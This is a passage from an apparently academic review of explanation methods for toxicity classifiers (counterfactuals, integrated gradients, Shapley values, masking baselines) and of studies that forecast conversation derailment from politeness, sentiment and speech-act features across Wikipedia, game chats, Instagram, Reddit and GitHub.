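There can be many such edits, and some are hard to make sense of. *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (2026) gives examples from a related task, in which a language model continues a prompt and a classifier scores the continuation. One model continued "A Florida teacher was suspended last month for forcing a" with toxic text in 24 of 100 runs. Masking "forcing" cut this to 1 in 100, masking "for" cut it to 0, and masking "a" cut it to 4. All three results are below the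 threshold of 5, so each edit is a correct counterfactual explanation. A platform that shows users only one explanation has to choose, and users are unlikely to be satisfied if told that their message would have been fine without the word "for".

### Integrated gradients

An analyst with access to the network's internals can use gradients, which measure how fast the score changes as each input number changes. A language model turns each token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, so the analyst can combine the gradients for those numbers into one attribution for the token.

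A plain gradient fails where the score has levelled off. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of an output that climbs from 0 to 1 as a feature goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At a feature value of 2 the gradient is zero, although the feature produced the whole output. A message that already scores 0.99 has much the same problem. Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a neutral baseline input x′, moves in a straight line to the real input x, and adds up the gradients on the way:

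IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the network's output, and α goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the message. As with Shapley values, the attributions sum to the difference between the message's score and the baseline's. A program approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, and this number does not grow with the length of the message.

The two methods can still divide the same total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues use the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, where both inputs are 0 at the baseline and their actual values are 1 and 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input that is 1, because it is the smaller one all along the path. Shapley values give each input half, since neither can raise the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it somewhat subjective which answer is better.

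Integrated gradients can't be computed for a service such as Perspective API, which returns a score but no gradients. The neutral baseline is also harder to choose for text than for images, where a black image is a natural choice. A neutral message could be all zeros, all padding or all masks, and *Global Explanations of Neural Networks* (2019) still listed the choice of baseline as an open question. The points along the path from the baseline to the message are also odd inputs, because there is usually no word halfway between a mask and "useless".

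### Settings that change the answer

Two analysts can apply the same method to the same message and classifier and get different attributions, because the method leaves several choices to the analyst. One is which output to explain. The Shapley values above divide up the score, but an analyst could instead divide up the log-odds, as logistic regression does, or the decision (1 for removal and 0 for leaving the message up).

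| Output explained | "pretty" | "useless" | Share for "pretty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.075 | 0.475 | 14% |
| Log-odds | 0.30 | 3.05 | 9% |
| Decision, with a threshold of 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |

The last row is correct, although it looks strange. Only the full message crosses the threshold, so both words are necessary and neither is sufficient. A platform explaining why it removed the message and an engineer explaining the score could publish quite different numbers for the same two words.

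Attributions also depend on how the text is divided into units. Transformers often split rare words into pieces, and an attribution to half a word means little. Users also split words on purpose. One comment that Dhara and Sheth analysed begins "What a more on", presumably to get "moron" past a filter, and deleting "more" or "on" separately tests only fragments of the insult. LIME's usual text setting ignores word order and removes all copies of a word together, so three uses of "you" in a message share one coefficient.

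Charts of correct attributions can be unreadable in some languages. Zia and Malik drew standard SHAP and LIME charts for hate-speech classifiers in Urdu, Arabic, Hebrew and Persian, then used text-recognition software to read the word labels. It misread between 82% and 98% of the characters because the plotting software had drawn the letters in the wrong order or failed to join them. The attribution scores were valid, but a moderator could not have told which words they belonged to.

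The number of queries affects how long an explanation takes and how stable it is. Ribeiro and colleagues needed under three seconds on a laptop for 5,000 queries to a random forest, but about ten minutes to explain one prediction by a large image network. LIME makes its deletions at random, so its results can change from run to run. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) generally allowed each method 1,000 passes through the network per explanation. They then kept only the words that a method had selected and measured how much of the model's confidence remained. In nine of ten comparisons, LIME's words did worse than the best of a batch of random selections, although the random search had the advantage of picking its winner by that same measure.

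### What goes in the gap?

Every method that deletes words needs a way to handle the gap. An analyst can close it up, insert the model's mask token, set the numbers that represent the word to zero, or block the network's attention to that position. The classifier then has to score text unlike anything in ordinary training data, such as "You are so" followed by a blank.

Replacing a token with padding to measure its importance can distort the attribution, as Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020) show in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*. A sentiment classifier gave "It's also, clearly, great fun" a positive score of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the score to 0.890, which would suggest that the comma carried sentiment. Replacing it with the word "a" lowered the score only to 0.977.

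One solution is to try many replacements for the removed word. BERT, a language model trained to fill in missing words, estimates how likely each word is in the gap, and the analyst averages the classifier's scores using these likelihoods as weights. Across 500 explanations, the average attribution of neutral words fell from 0.175 to 0.053 on a log-odds scale. BERT has over 30,000 possible tokens for each position, so the program skips the very unlikely ones. Another drawback for toxicity is that the likely words to follow "you are so" include other insults. The average score therefore stays high without "useless", and the word gets a smaller attribution even though it may be what made the message abusive.

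Hase and colleagues compared five replacements by deleting 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random and measuring how much accuracy the models lost. The mask token and blocked attention did best. Averaging over likely words was regularly more than ten percentage points worse than the best method, which seems to contradict Kim and colleagues, but the tests were very different. Filling one gap in an intact sentence is easier than filling most of a sentence, where the language model may well give it a new meaning.

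The usual objection to scoring texts with words removed or masked is that an analyst can't tell whether the score fell because information was missing or because the input was strange. Hase and colleagues find this unconvincing for a single trained model, since only the change in words could have changed the output. They object instead that people expect an attribution to reflect what the model learned from its data, and it may not. Suppose a model learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary, and an analyst masks the only word in the input. Every attribution is then the word's score minus the score of a lone mask. The model never learned a score for the mask, so the mask's score depends largely on the model's design, the training settings and the random starting weights. Two equally good classifiers could therefore give different explanations just because their starting weights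 differed.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2023) reports direct evidence of the problem. With every token masked, ordinary fine-tuned models did worse than always guessing the most common class, even though a fully masked text gives no reason to guess any other.

### Making the holes familiar

If a classifier has been trained only on intact texts, one solution is to add texts with missing tokens to its training data. Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training text with half or more of its tokens removed, under the same label as the original. Accuracy on deliberately damaged texts rose by up to 22.9 points, while accuracy on intact texts fell by 0.7 points on average. After this training, the choice of what to put in place of removed tokens made almost no difference. Madsen and colleagues masked anywhere from none to all of the tokens in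 half of each training batch, and their classifiers lost no accuracy on intact texts across 16 datasets.

Retraining a classifier on comments with words removed changes what its scores measure. A toxic comment keeps its label even after the insult is removed, so the model learns to estimate from the remaining words whether the full message was toxic. A score of 0.30 for "you are so" followed by a blank would partly reflect how often such sentences end in an insult. That is a reasonable baseline, close to the one in Lundberg and Lee's definition of SHAP, but it is not the toxicity of the remaining words. Unless the platform also deploys the retrained model, the explanations will describe a classifier it doesn't use.

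Deleting one word at a time works fairly well once the classifier is used to text with missing words. Madsen and colleagues masked words in order of importance and measured how much faster performance fell than with a random order. On film reviews, one-word deletion scored 51.6 and integrated gradients 31.8, but on a synthetic question-answering task both scored about 40. The test works by masking words, which favours methods that do the same.

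The newest proposal, *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), leaves the classifier unchanged and fits a linear correction to its outputs. The correction is meant to make the output for a text with missing words match the original output for the full text. It has only six parameters for a classifier with two classes. In tests on medical images, text and tables, it often outperformed retraining. However, it requires the model's raw class scores, which some paid language-model services don't provide.

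The correction may also suit toxicity classifiers less well. Sridhar and colleagues measure the distortion by how much removing features shifts the mix of predicted classes. But a message is often abusive because of one or two words, and random deletion will remove them from many messages. The share of toxic predictions should therefore fall, and a correction that restores it could hide part of the effect the analyst wants to measure.

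### An example with RoBERTa

Dhara and Sheth applied both Shapley values and integrated gradients to their news-comment classifier. The Shapley values concentrated on a few charged words. In comments that the classifier rightly flagged, these words were mostly open insults, which made the explanation intuitive. In comments that it wrongly flagged, the values sometimes concentrated on a single swear word or political term that was harmless in context, as in a sarcastic remark about "Lady" Hillary looking down on the "deplorable masses".

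Integrated gradients spread the score across more words. For one comment that the classifier correctly classified as non-toxic, the top tokens were "away" (0.221), "war" (0.195) and "to" (0.165), followed closely by "http". Dhara and Sheth interpret the spread as a sign that the method is more sensitive to context but less clear. The spread could equally be noise, since it is hard to see why "to" should matter so much.

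The researchers chose the cases for this comparison partly by how confident the classifier was, and they did not measure faithfulness. Their printed examples use two flagged comments for Shapley values and a harmless one for integrated gradients, so some of the contrast may come from the comments. Their description of the methods doesn't specify the baseline or what replaced the hidden words, and both can change the result. The classifier's 94% accuracy adds little support, since always predicting the most common label for these comments would be 92% accurate. Such contrasts are common, and a later section covers disagreement between methods.

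### From single messages to a global list

Analysts often combine local attributions into a ranking of words for the whole classifier, and the method they use can reverse the order. Suppose that in 10,000 messages a slur appears 4 times and adds 0.80 to the score each time, while "you" appears 4,000 times and adds 0.02 each time. The slur ranks above "you" by average contribution per appearance but below it by total contribution, 3.2 to 80.

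| Way of combining | Slur | "you" |
|---|---|---|
| Average over messages with the word | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Average over all messages | 0.0003 | 0.008 |
| Square root of the total | 1.8 | 8.9 |

Li and colleagues average a word's importance over the texts that contain it, which favours rare, extreme vocabulary. In their best film-review model, "masterpiece", "sweetest" and "dreadful" ranked highest. SHAP rankings usually average the absolute values over all messages, while Ribeiro and colleagues take the square root of the summed absolute weights. Both methods rank "you" first. All three formulas are valid, but a list that doesn't state its formula could be showing either the strongest words or the most common ones.

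Every way of averaging a word's effect across messages loses the context. In the film reviews, Li and colleagues found words whose removal helped the classifier, such as "shame" in a favourable review of a film that "evokes shame" in its audience, and "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer". If a word raises the score by 0.3 in half of its messages and lowers it by 0.3 in the other half, its signed average is zero and its absolute average is 0.3. Neither average shows that the word raises some scores and lowers others. Interactions between words are also lost, because "pretty" would get one position in the list whether it came before "useless" or "good".

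Ribeiro and colleagues also offer the alternative of showing people a small set of complete messages with their attributions, which keeps the context. A program picks the messages one at a time, each time adding the one whose explanation covers the most important words not yet represented. In an experiment with 100 people per condition, participants saw explanations from two text classifiers and judged which would work better on new data. They were right more often when the program had picked the examples than when the examples were random.

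## Which text and sentiment features turn out to matter?

### Politeness on Wikipedia

The best-controlled evidence on early warning signs comes from Wikipedia. Zhang and colleagues matched 1,270 conversations in 635 pairs, each with one that derailed and one that stayed civil. They kept only attacks by one of the two editors who had opened the conversation, which excludes passing vandals. Both conversations in a pair come from the same talk page, so a model can't score well just by recognising topics that attract attacks, such as politics and religion.

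The researchers measured two kinds of feature in the first comment and the first reply. The 19 politeness features come from linguistic research on how people soften or sharpen what they say. They include thanks, greetings, "please", hedges, direct questions and sentences that begin with "you". The other six features are prompt types. A program grouped phrases that tend to draw similar replies, and the researchers then named the groups: factual checks, moderation disputes, coordination, casual remarks, action statements and opinions. For example, "Let me know if you agree" is a coordination prompt.

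One of the pairs is about the article on the Dyatlov Pass incident, the unexplained deaths of nine hikers in the Urals in 1959. The conversation that derailed opens with a blunt question about why the article leaves something out, and the reply is another pointed question. The one that stayed civil opens with a question too, but the editor adds "It seems" and "I don't think", and the reply gives an answer. Zhang and colleagues found similar differences across the whole dataset:

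| | More common before an attack | More common when the conversation stayed civil |
|---|---|---|
| First comment | Direct questions, sentences starting with "you", factual checks | Greetings, thanks, hedges, coordination, opinions |
| First reply | "You" and other second-person pronouns | Sentences starting with "I" or "we" |

The differences for factual checks, opinions, and thanks and hedges in the first comment are weaker. They were significant in an ordinary test, but not in a stricter one that accounts for the number of cues tested.

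Editors who do not go on to attack can also show these signs. When the eventual attacker started the conversation, the other editor's reply had more second-person pronouns than replies in civil conversations. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the second editor was pushing back against a first hint of aggression, and perhaps escalating it. A moderator who saw this cue in a message therefore could not infer that its author was the likely attacker.

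To find out how much the cues predict together, the researchers trained logistic regressions to pick the conversation in each pair that would derail:

| Features | Number of features | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Editors' experience and anonymity | 5 | 51.2% |
| Presence of positive or negative words | 4 | 55.4% |
| All common words | 5,000 | 56.7% |
| Prompt types | 12 | 59.2% |
| Politeness | 38 | 60.5% |
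| Perspective toxicity scores | 2 | 60.5% |
| Politeness and prompt types | 50 | 61.6% |
| Politeness, prompt types and Perspective scores | 52 | 64.9% |
| People | | 72.0% |

Performance with the 50 features is a little over halfway between chance (50%) and human performance. The human figure is rough because it comes from the majority votes of three volunteers on only 100 pairs, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 63% to 81%.

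Perspective's scores predicted attacks as well as all 38 politeness features did, which is surprising because the researchers had selected opening comments that scored below 0.4. Zhang and colleagues consider the comparison unfair to their features, since Perspective was trained on labelled Wikipedia comments and was used to help select the conversations. Combining Perspective's scores with the politeness and prompt features raised accuracy to 64.9%, so those features contain some information that a toxicity score lacks.

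### The strongest words in a message

The four sentiment features in that table are crude, which may be why sentiment looks like a weak predictor. They record only whether each comment contains a positive word and whether it contains a negative one. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury found that over 70% of the messages with a negative word also have a positive one, so these features hardly distinguish one message from another.

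The two researchers had already built a more refined tool for detecting toxic messages that users had disguised. A user can type "kl urself" to get past a keyword filter, but the sentiment of a message is harder to hide. *Toxicité et Sentiment* (Brassard-Gourdeau, 2019), the master's thesis behind both papers, reports that sentiment features improved detection slightly on ordinary messages and raised accuracy by up to 3% on messages with disguised words.

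The tool combines three sentiment lexicons, lists of words marked as positive or negative. SentiWordNet, the largest, gives each word a positive and a negative score between 0 and 1. Afinn uses a single scale from −5 to 5, and the Bing Liu lexicon only sorts words into positive and negative lists. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury converted all three to a scale from 0 to 1, with separate lists for nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and added each word's scores together. The tool treats idioms as single words, because "give up" is negative even though neither word is negative on its own. For each message, it outputs the scores of the three most positive words and the three most negative.

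In one Wikipedia conversation, an editor apologises for saying that mediation has "failed" (0.47) and that the repetition is "unbelievable" (0.46). The reply calls a dispute process "pretty useless" and includes the words "problem" and "worst". The apology and the use of "I" led the politeness features to point to a civil conversation. But the negative words in the reply score 0.60 to 0.78, and the model correctly predicted an attack when it included the sentiment features. The only strong positive word in either message is "pretty" (0.59), which here makes "useless" harsher. This is one reason the most positive word in a message is a weak predictor of whether the conversation will stay civil.

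Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury also tested a feature for overall tone, which records whether the positive or the negative scores in each message add up to more. These are their results on the Wikipedia pairs:

| Features | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Overall tone | 50.8% |
| Presence of positive or negative words | 51.3% |
| Strongest positive and negative words | 55.7% |
| Politeness and prompt types | 58.6% |
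| Politeness, prompt types and strongest words | 60.5% |

Four of the top 14 features, ranked by the size of their regression coefficients, were sentiment features. Three of these predicted an attack. Two were scores for the harshest words in the opening comment, and one was the score for the third harshest word in the reply. The fourth, the score for the third most positive word in the reply, predicted continued civility.

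The researchers suspected that the number of positive words mattered more than their strength. They retrained the model using one to seven positive or negative words per message. The best version used five positive and two negative words and was about one percentage point more accurate. The fourth and fifth most positive words of the first message were now among the top predictors of civility. The researchers concluded that keeping a conversation healthy takes many weak positive words, while a few strong negative words can turn it toxic.

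### How solid is the gain from sentiment?

The evidence for the finer features depends partly on which paper's figure for the crude ones is right. Zhang and colleagues got 55.4% using the presence of positive and negative words, but Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury got 51.3% when they reran the test. Using word strength improves on the second figure by more than four percentage points, but on the first by only 0.3. The two teams split the data into training and test sets differently, but that may not explain such a large gap between their results.

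The combined result has a similar problem, because its accuracy of 60.5% with sentiment is lower than the 61.6% that Zhang and colleagues reached without it. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury describe the original set as 13 politeness features and six prompt types per message, or 38 features for two messages. Zhang and colleagues list 50. If the later model lacked some of the politeness features, sentiment may only have made up for part of the loss.

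The improvement from 58.6% to 60.5% is also small, about 12 of the 635 pairs. It appeared in all ten runs, which shows that it doesn't depend on one favorable split of the data. But every run used the same pairs, and with 635 pairs, an accuracy near 60% has a standard error of about 1.9 points, which is as large as the improvement itself.

Some of the gain may come from sentiment features detecting abuse that is already in the model's input. In one of the paper's examples, the reply apologises for an edit, then calls the other editor "dumb" and adds an obscenity. This conversation should have been excluded, but the filter for civil openings discarded a conversation only if all three crowdworkers objected to the same part of it.

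The claim about weak positive words is less secure than the one about strong negative words. The extra accuracy is only about six pairs, and it comes from the best of several versions, one of which could easily have come out a point ahead by chance. The score of the fifth most positive word also tends to be higher in longer messages, since a short message may not have five positive words. Length probably does not fully explain the result, because Zhang and colleagues found that word count alone predicted nothing. The features also overlap by design (the third most positive word can never score higher than the second), so their separate coefficients are hard to interpret.

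### The ranking from the game chat

In the game chats, the task was to predict from ten messages whether a moderator would act on the next one. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury represented each message with 19 politeness and prompt features and seven sentiment features. They trained a logistic regression and a recurrent neural network, which carries information forward from one message to the next.

| Model | Accuracy without sentiment | Accuracy with sentiment | F1 with sentiment |
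|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 50.9% | 57.4% | 0.564 |
| Recurrent network | 60.6% | 61.7% | 0.691 |
| Always guessing "act" | 54% | 54% | 0.70 |

Adding sentiment improved the regression by 6.5 points, but almost half of that gain only brought it up to the level of always guessing "act". The network was already 6.6 points above that level without sentiment, and adding sentiment improved it by another 1.1. Each test set had about 2,700 chats, so the standard error for a single test set is nearly as large as the 1.1-point gain, although averaging over ten runs makes the figure somewhat steadier.

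The F1 scores are harder to judge because the paper does not specify which outcome counts as positive. If moderator action is the positive outcome, no model beats always guessing "act". If an ignored report is the positive outcome, always guessing "ignore" scores 0.63, which the network beats and the regression doesn't.

The published ranking uses the regression's coefficients, so it describes the weaker model. The recurrent network has no single coefficient for each feature. Without sentiment, it outperforms the regression by almost ten points on the same 190 features. This advantage must come from the features' order or combinations, which the regression coefficients don't show.

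Phrases such as "would you" and "could you", which the paper calls the subjunctive, are among the strongest predictors of an ignored report. Moderators ignored the report in two thirds of the chats containing them, compared with 46% overall. However, these phrases appeared in less than 1% of chats, or fewer than 270. If a program always predicted "act", switching to "ignore" for these chats would raise its accuracy by at most 0.3 percentage points. The feature can still rank high because a raw coefficient does not reflect how often a feature occurs. Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury themselves dismiss it as insignificant in practice.

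Other features are more common and predict the same outcome in both datasets. Hedging words, first-person pronouns and greetings such as "hey" predict a healthy conversation, while strong negative words predict trouble. The researchers take this as evidence that a preemptive system can work across different communities. The overlap is encouraging because one dataset contains long comments about encyclopedia articles and the other contains four-word messages between players. But the researchers trained a separate model for each dataset and never tested a model from one on the other.

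The shared cues may also work differently in the Wikipedia conversations and the game chats. The Wikipedia conversations had to start civilly, but the game chats did not, so a strong negative word in a chat may come from a fight already under way. The theory about weak positive words barely applies to the chats, because it depends on the fifth most positive word in a message, and a four-word message doesn't have one.

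### Evidence from outside the message

Moderators often have information beyond the text of a conversation, and models given some of that information rank features quite differently from text-only models. The largest early example comes from the online game *League of Legends*. Its developer, Riot Games, ran a system called the Tribunal, in which experienced players judged others who had been reported many times. Each case contained the chat logs, scores and reports from up to five matches. About 100 to 150 reviewers voted on each case and the majority decided, according to *Exploring Cyberbullying and Other Toxic Behavior in Team Competition Online Games* (Kwak, Blackburn and Han, 2015).

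Blackburn and Kwak (2014), in *STFU NOOB! Predicting Crowdsourced Decisions on Toxic Behavior in Online Games*, collected 1.46 million of these cases and trained random forests to predict the verdicts. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen punished case above a randomly chosen pardoned one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models that used only in-game performance, only the reports or only the chat did about equally well, each with an AUC of about 0.72. Combining all three raised the AUC to 0.80.

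The top feature overall was the average valence of the accused player's words. Valence is a rating of how pleasant a word is, from 1 to 9, taken from a psychological study of 1,034 English words. The next four features were the number of teammates who reported verbal abuse, the number of messages the player sent in matches reported for verbal abuse, the number sent in matches reported for offensive language, and the number of verbal-abuse reports that included a comment. Kills, deaths and other measures of play ranked sixth or lower.

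Even the top-ranked feature, valence, differed only slightly between the two groups, averaging 5.725 for punished players and 5.779 for pardoned players. Blackburn and Kwak ranked the features by information gain, which measures how much knowing one feature reduces uncertainty about the verdict. Information gain is calculated for each feature separately, so the ranking describes the data and does not show how the random forest used the features.

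Average tone was the best single feature for the Tribunal model but useless for the Wikipedia model, probably because the tasks are so different. The Tribunal model had a player's chat from up to five whole matches, including any abuse that led to the reports. The Wikipedia model had only one comment and one reply, both chosen for their civility, and an average over so few words is unlikely to reveal much.

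The ranking of features can also depend on the outcome being predicted. When Blackburn and Kwak predicted which players reviewers would pardon by an overwhelming majority, chat was the best of the three sources, with an AUC of 0.83. Chat was the worst at predicting overwhelming votes to punish, at 0.62, while reports were the best, at 0.69. Blackburn and Kwak suggest that reviewers need the context in the chat to pardon a player, and may weigh different evidence when they punish.

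On Instagram, the most useful addition was information about the person who received the abuse. Liu, Guberman and colleagues (2018), in *Forecasting the presence and intensity of hostility on Instagram*, collected 1,134 posts with about 31,000 comments, mostly from accounts that appeared to belong to American teenagers. One task was to predict from a run of harmless comments whether a hostile one would follow. Another was to predict from the first hostile comment whether a post would receive at least ten hostile comments or only that one.

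| Features | AUC: will hostility appear? (three hours ahead) | AUC: will it escalate? |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the comments so far | 0.790 | 0.808 |
| Words + commenters' earlier remarks elsewhere | 0.707 | 0.786 |
| Words + number of users and mentions | 0.791 | 0.817 |
| Words + trend in hostility | 0.790 | 0.825 |
| Words + lists of offensive terms | 0.792 | 0.827 |
| Words + comments on the author's previous post | 0.828 | 0.842 |
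| Words + separate features for the latest comment | 0.779 | 0.879 |
| Best combination | 0.843 | 0.913 |

Comments on the author's previous post helped most in predicting whether hostility would appear, which suggests that some people attract it repeatedly. Including what the commenters had said elsewhere made the predictions worse. Liu and colleagues attribute this to newcomers, because in 494 of the 591 posts with hostility, the first hostile comment came from someone who had not yet commented there. For the Wikipedia dataset, by contrast, the researchers had selected conversations in which the attacker was one of the first two speakers. A feature's importance can therefore depend on which participants could be the attacker in the selected conversations.

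The latest comment was the most informative for predicting escalation, and it is by definition the first hostile one. More hostility tended to follow if that comment mentioned a user, contained "you" or included profanity. Second-person pronouns are thus a warning sign on both Instagram and Wikipedia, even though the Instagram model's input included an openly hostile comment.

Liu and colleagues list four main predictors of hostility: earlier hostility towards the author, profanity aimed at a user, the number of participants and the trend in hostility so far. Their results support the last two only for predicting escalation. In predicting whether hostility would appear at all, the number of participants added 0.001 to the AUC and the trend added nothing.

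The way the posts were chosen probably also made the words look more predictive. Most of the hostile posts were found by searching for keywords common in abuse, and the comparison posts were chosen because they contained none of those keywords. So even the harmless comments in the two groups may come from people who talk differently, which would help a model tell the groups apart without detecting any sign of coming hostility.

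### When the model already has the words

Adding a sentiment feature may not help much if a model already has the words of the message. Almerekhi, Kwak and colleagues (2020) tested this on Reddit in *Are These Comments Triggering?*. They defined a toxicity trigger as a harmless comment that receives a toxic reply, and trained a recurrent network to tell triggers from other harmless comments. Using word embeddings alone, the network was 72.8% accurate on a dataset in which half the comments were triggers.

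A feature for shifts in sentiment, based on the same Afinn lexicon that Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury used, raised this only to 72.9%. Shifts in topic raised it to 73.8%, and the content of the earlier discussion to 74.0%. All three together raised it to 78.2%, a gain more than twice the sum of their separate gains, so testing the features one at a time would have underestimated them.

Sentiment may have a tiny effect because the word representations already contain most of it. In the game-chat study, the models had only politeness markers and prompt types, not words, so a lexicon could add much more. On Instagram, where the model already had the words, the list of offensive terms added only 0.002 to the AUC for predicting the appearance of hostility. Another possible explanation is that the sentiment feature is coarse. It adds up the scores of a whole comment, and such sums didn't work on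 Wikipedia either.

Another weakness of word-based rankings is that they pick up the topic. *PROVOKE* (Almerekhi, Kwak and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up covering the 100 largest Reddit communities, found that words such as "racist" and "women" marked triggers across all of them. Other words marked triggers only in particular communities, such as "overwatch", the name of a game, in a community about games. These words identify the subjects people fight over, but not how to discuss those subjects without a fight, which Zhang and colleagues tried to isolate by comparing conversations from the same page.

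Both Reddit studies also used their own toxicity classifiers to decide which replies were toxic. If a classifier wrongly treats a word as abusive, the comments that precede replies containing that word could look like triggers.

### Speech acts

Fine-tuned language models now predict derailment better than hand-made features do, but *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (Yuan, De Kock and Leckie, 2026) found a use for such features in training. The study used speech acts, which are things people do by saying something, such as complaining, apologising or criticising. A large language model labelled every sentence in the training conversations with any of 50 speech acts or "other".

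The labels are meant to capture what a listener would understand. "Yeah, you're right" followed by a sarcastic concession counts as disagreeing and criticising, whereas a sentiment lexicon would register only a positive word. The researchers labelled 85 sentences by hand, and their agreement with the language model was moderate for the full list of labels (a Cohen's kappa of 0.53, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) and very high (0.88) when they merged the list into five broad types.

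Yuan and colleagues then trained RoBERTa, the language model that Dhara and Sheth used for news comments, to recognise the speech acts as well as predict derailment. The finished model takes only the text as input. Their "parallel" version can use everything the model has extracted from the text to predict derailment, while their "sequential" version uses only the model's estimates of the speech acts.

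The table gives the area under the precision–recall curve, which measures how well a model ranks conversations that derail above those that don't. Each figure is an average over several training set sizes. Random ranking would score 50 on Wikipedia and Reddit and 23 on GitHub, where programmers work on software together.

| Training data → test data | RoBERTa alone | Parallel design without speech acts | Parallel design with speech acts | Sequential design |
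|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia → Wikipedia | 64.1 | 65.4 | 66.9 | 62.8 |
| Reddit → Reddit | 66.7 | 66.9 | 67.9 | 65.0 |
| GitHub → GitHub | 57.2 | 58.5 | 66.8 | 54.8 |
| Wikipedia → GitHub | 41.6 | 41.2 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Reddit → GitHub | 42.9 | 41.9 | 48.4 | 53.1 |

Speech acts helped most when training data was scarce or came from a different kind of site. On GitHub, with only 538 training conversations, they added more than eight points to the parallel design. On Reddit the average gain was one point, and RoBERTa alone was slightly ahead when trained on all 11,802 conversations. With enough examples, a language model seems to learn the useful patterns from the text alone. The GitHub results are less certain because the test set has only about 180 conversations.

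These results also test whether warning signs carry over between communities, which Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury could only infer from similar rankings. Models trained on Wikipedia or Reddit did much better than chance on GitHub, and did best when limited to speech acts. People criticise and complain in all three communities, even though the vocabulary of a software project is very different from that of an encyclopedia or a debate forum.

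The sequential version is easier to explain, since an analyst could rank 51 named speech acts instead of thousands of words. But when tested on the platform it was trained for, it scored below plain RoBERTa on all three sites. The names may also be less informative than they seem. The model did about as well with 18 categories as with 51, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may use the labels as a compact summary of the conversation without detecting the hidden intentions the finer categories were supposed to capture.

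## Does it matter where in the conversation a feature appears?

A model for preemptive prediction reads several messages, so a ranking of its features can also show which part of the conversation it relies on. This matters to platforms because if only the last few messages help predict an attack, moderators will never get much warning.

### How position enters a model

The simplest way to represent position is to give every message its own copy of each feature, as in the game-chat regression. An analyst can then read the effect of position directly from the ranking. But the model has to learn each copy separately, so what it learns about "you" in one message doesn't help with "you" in the next.

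A sequence model reads the messages in order and keeps a running summary of the conversation. After message t, the summary is

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

where xₜ holds the features of that message, hₜ₋₁ is the summary so far, and f is the same function at every step. The prediction comes from the last summary. A transformer usually receives the whole transcript as a single text, with markers between the messages. Neither design has a weight that belongs to "you, three messages ago", so analysts have to change the input and see how the predictions respond. They can hide whole messages (a grouped ablation, with each message as a group), shorten the history or shuffle the order.

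The Wikipedia study of politeness counted positions forward from the opening comment, while the game-chat study counted back from the reported message. Counting back from a report is possible only after someone has made one. In a live chat, the model would have to count back from the newest message, and its prediction would be about the next one.

### The last three messages in the game chat

Brassard-Gourdeau and Khoury took the 26 strongest predictors of each outcome, a tenth of the 260 features, and counted how many came from each message. The table in their paper has a blank cell, but Brassard-Gourdeau's thesis gives the full set:

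| Messages before the report | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictors of an ignored report ("health") | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Predictors of moderator action ("toxicity") | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The researchers concluded that predictors of a healthy conversation are spread evenly over its length, while predictors of toxicity are concentrated in the final three messages. In their view, a healthy conversation takes continuous effort, and a few bad messages can quickly spoil it. They also inferred a natural limit of about three messages on how far ahead a classifier can predict toxicity.

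The counts alone are weak evidence that position matters. If it made no difference, an average of 7.8 of the 26 predictors would fall in the last three messages. The count is 8 for the health predictors and 12 for the toxicity predictors. A one-sided binomial test gives a probability of about 0.06 for a count of 12 or more, and even this overstates the evidence, because the researchers chose the three-message window after seeing the counts. Six of the 12 come from the third message before the report. The last two messages together have the other 6, against 5.2 expected by chance.

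The test also assumes the features are independent, but the scores of the two most negative words in a message tend to rise and fall together. One unusual position can therefore put several features on the list. The counts also weight the strongest predictor the same as the twenty-sixth.

A second experiment is more convincing. The researchers trained both models again on only the last three messages, which removed 182 of the 260 features:

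| Model | Accuracy with 10 messages | Accuracy with 3 messages |
|---|---|---|
| Regression without sentiment | 50.9% | 51.7% |
| Regression with sentiment | 57.4% | 57.7% |
| Recurrent network without sentiment | 60.6% | 60.9% |
| Recurrent network with sentiment | 61.7% | 61.8% |

All four models did slightly better with less history. The differences are all smaller than the standard error, but there is no sign that the seven older messages helped. This result doesn't depend on the method used to rank features, and it holds for both the recurrent network and the weaker regression.

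### A limit of conversations or of these features?

The experiment shows that the older messages don't improve predictions made from the last three, but they may still contain a warning. If a quarrel has been building for ten messages, the older and newer messages will both have traces of it, so removing the older ones may not reduce accuracy. The same thing happens when an analyst removes one of two overlapping features. Testing whether an early warning is possible would require predicting from the seven older messages alone, and neither the paper nor the thesis reports that test. They also report results only for three and ten messages, not for one, two or all 49 that were available, so the results don't establish that three is the best number to use.

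The features may also contain too little information to make use of a longer history. Three four-word messages provide only twelve words of text. More than a dozen players often share a chat, sometimes with several conversations running at once, so a message from eight lines ago may belong to a different conversation. The features also don't record who is speaking or to whom. If one player insults the same teammate three times, the model receives the same input as if three players had each insulted someone once. Older messages might well help a model that could follow individual players.

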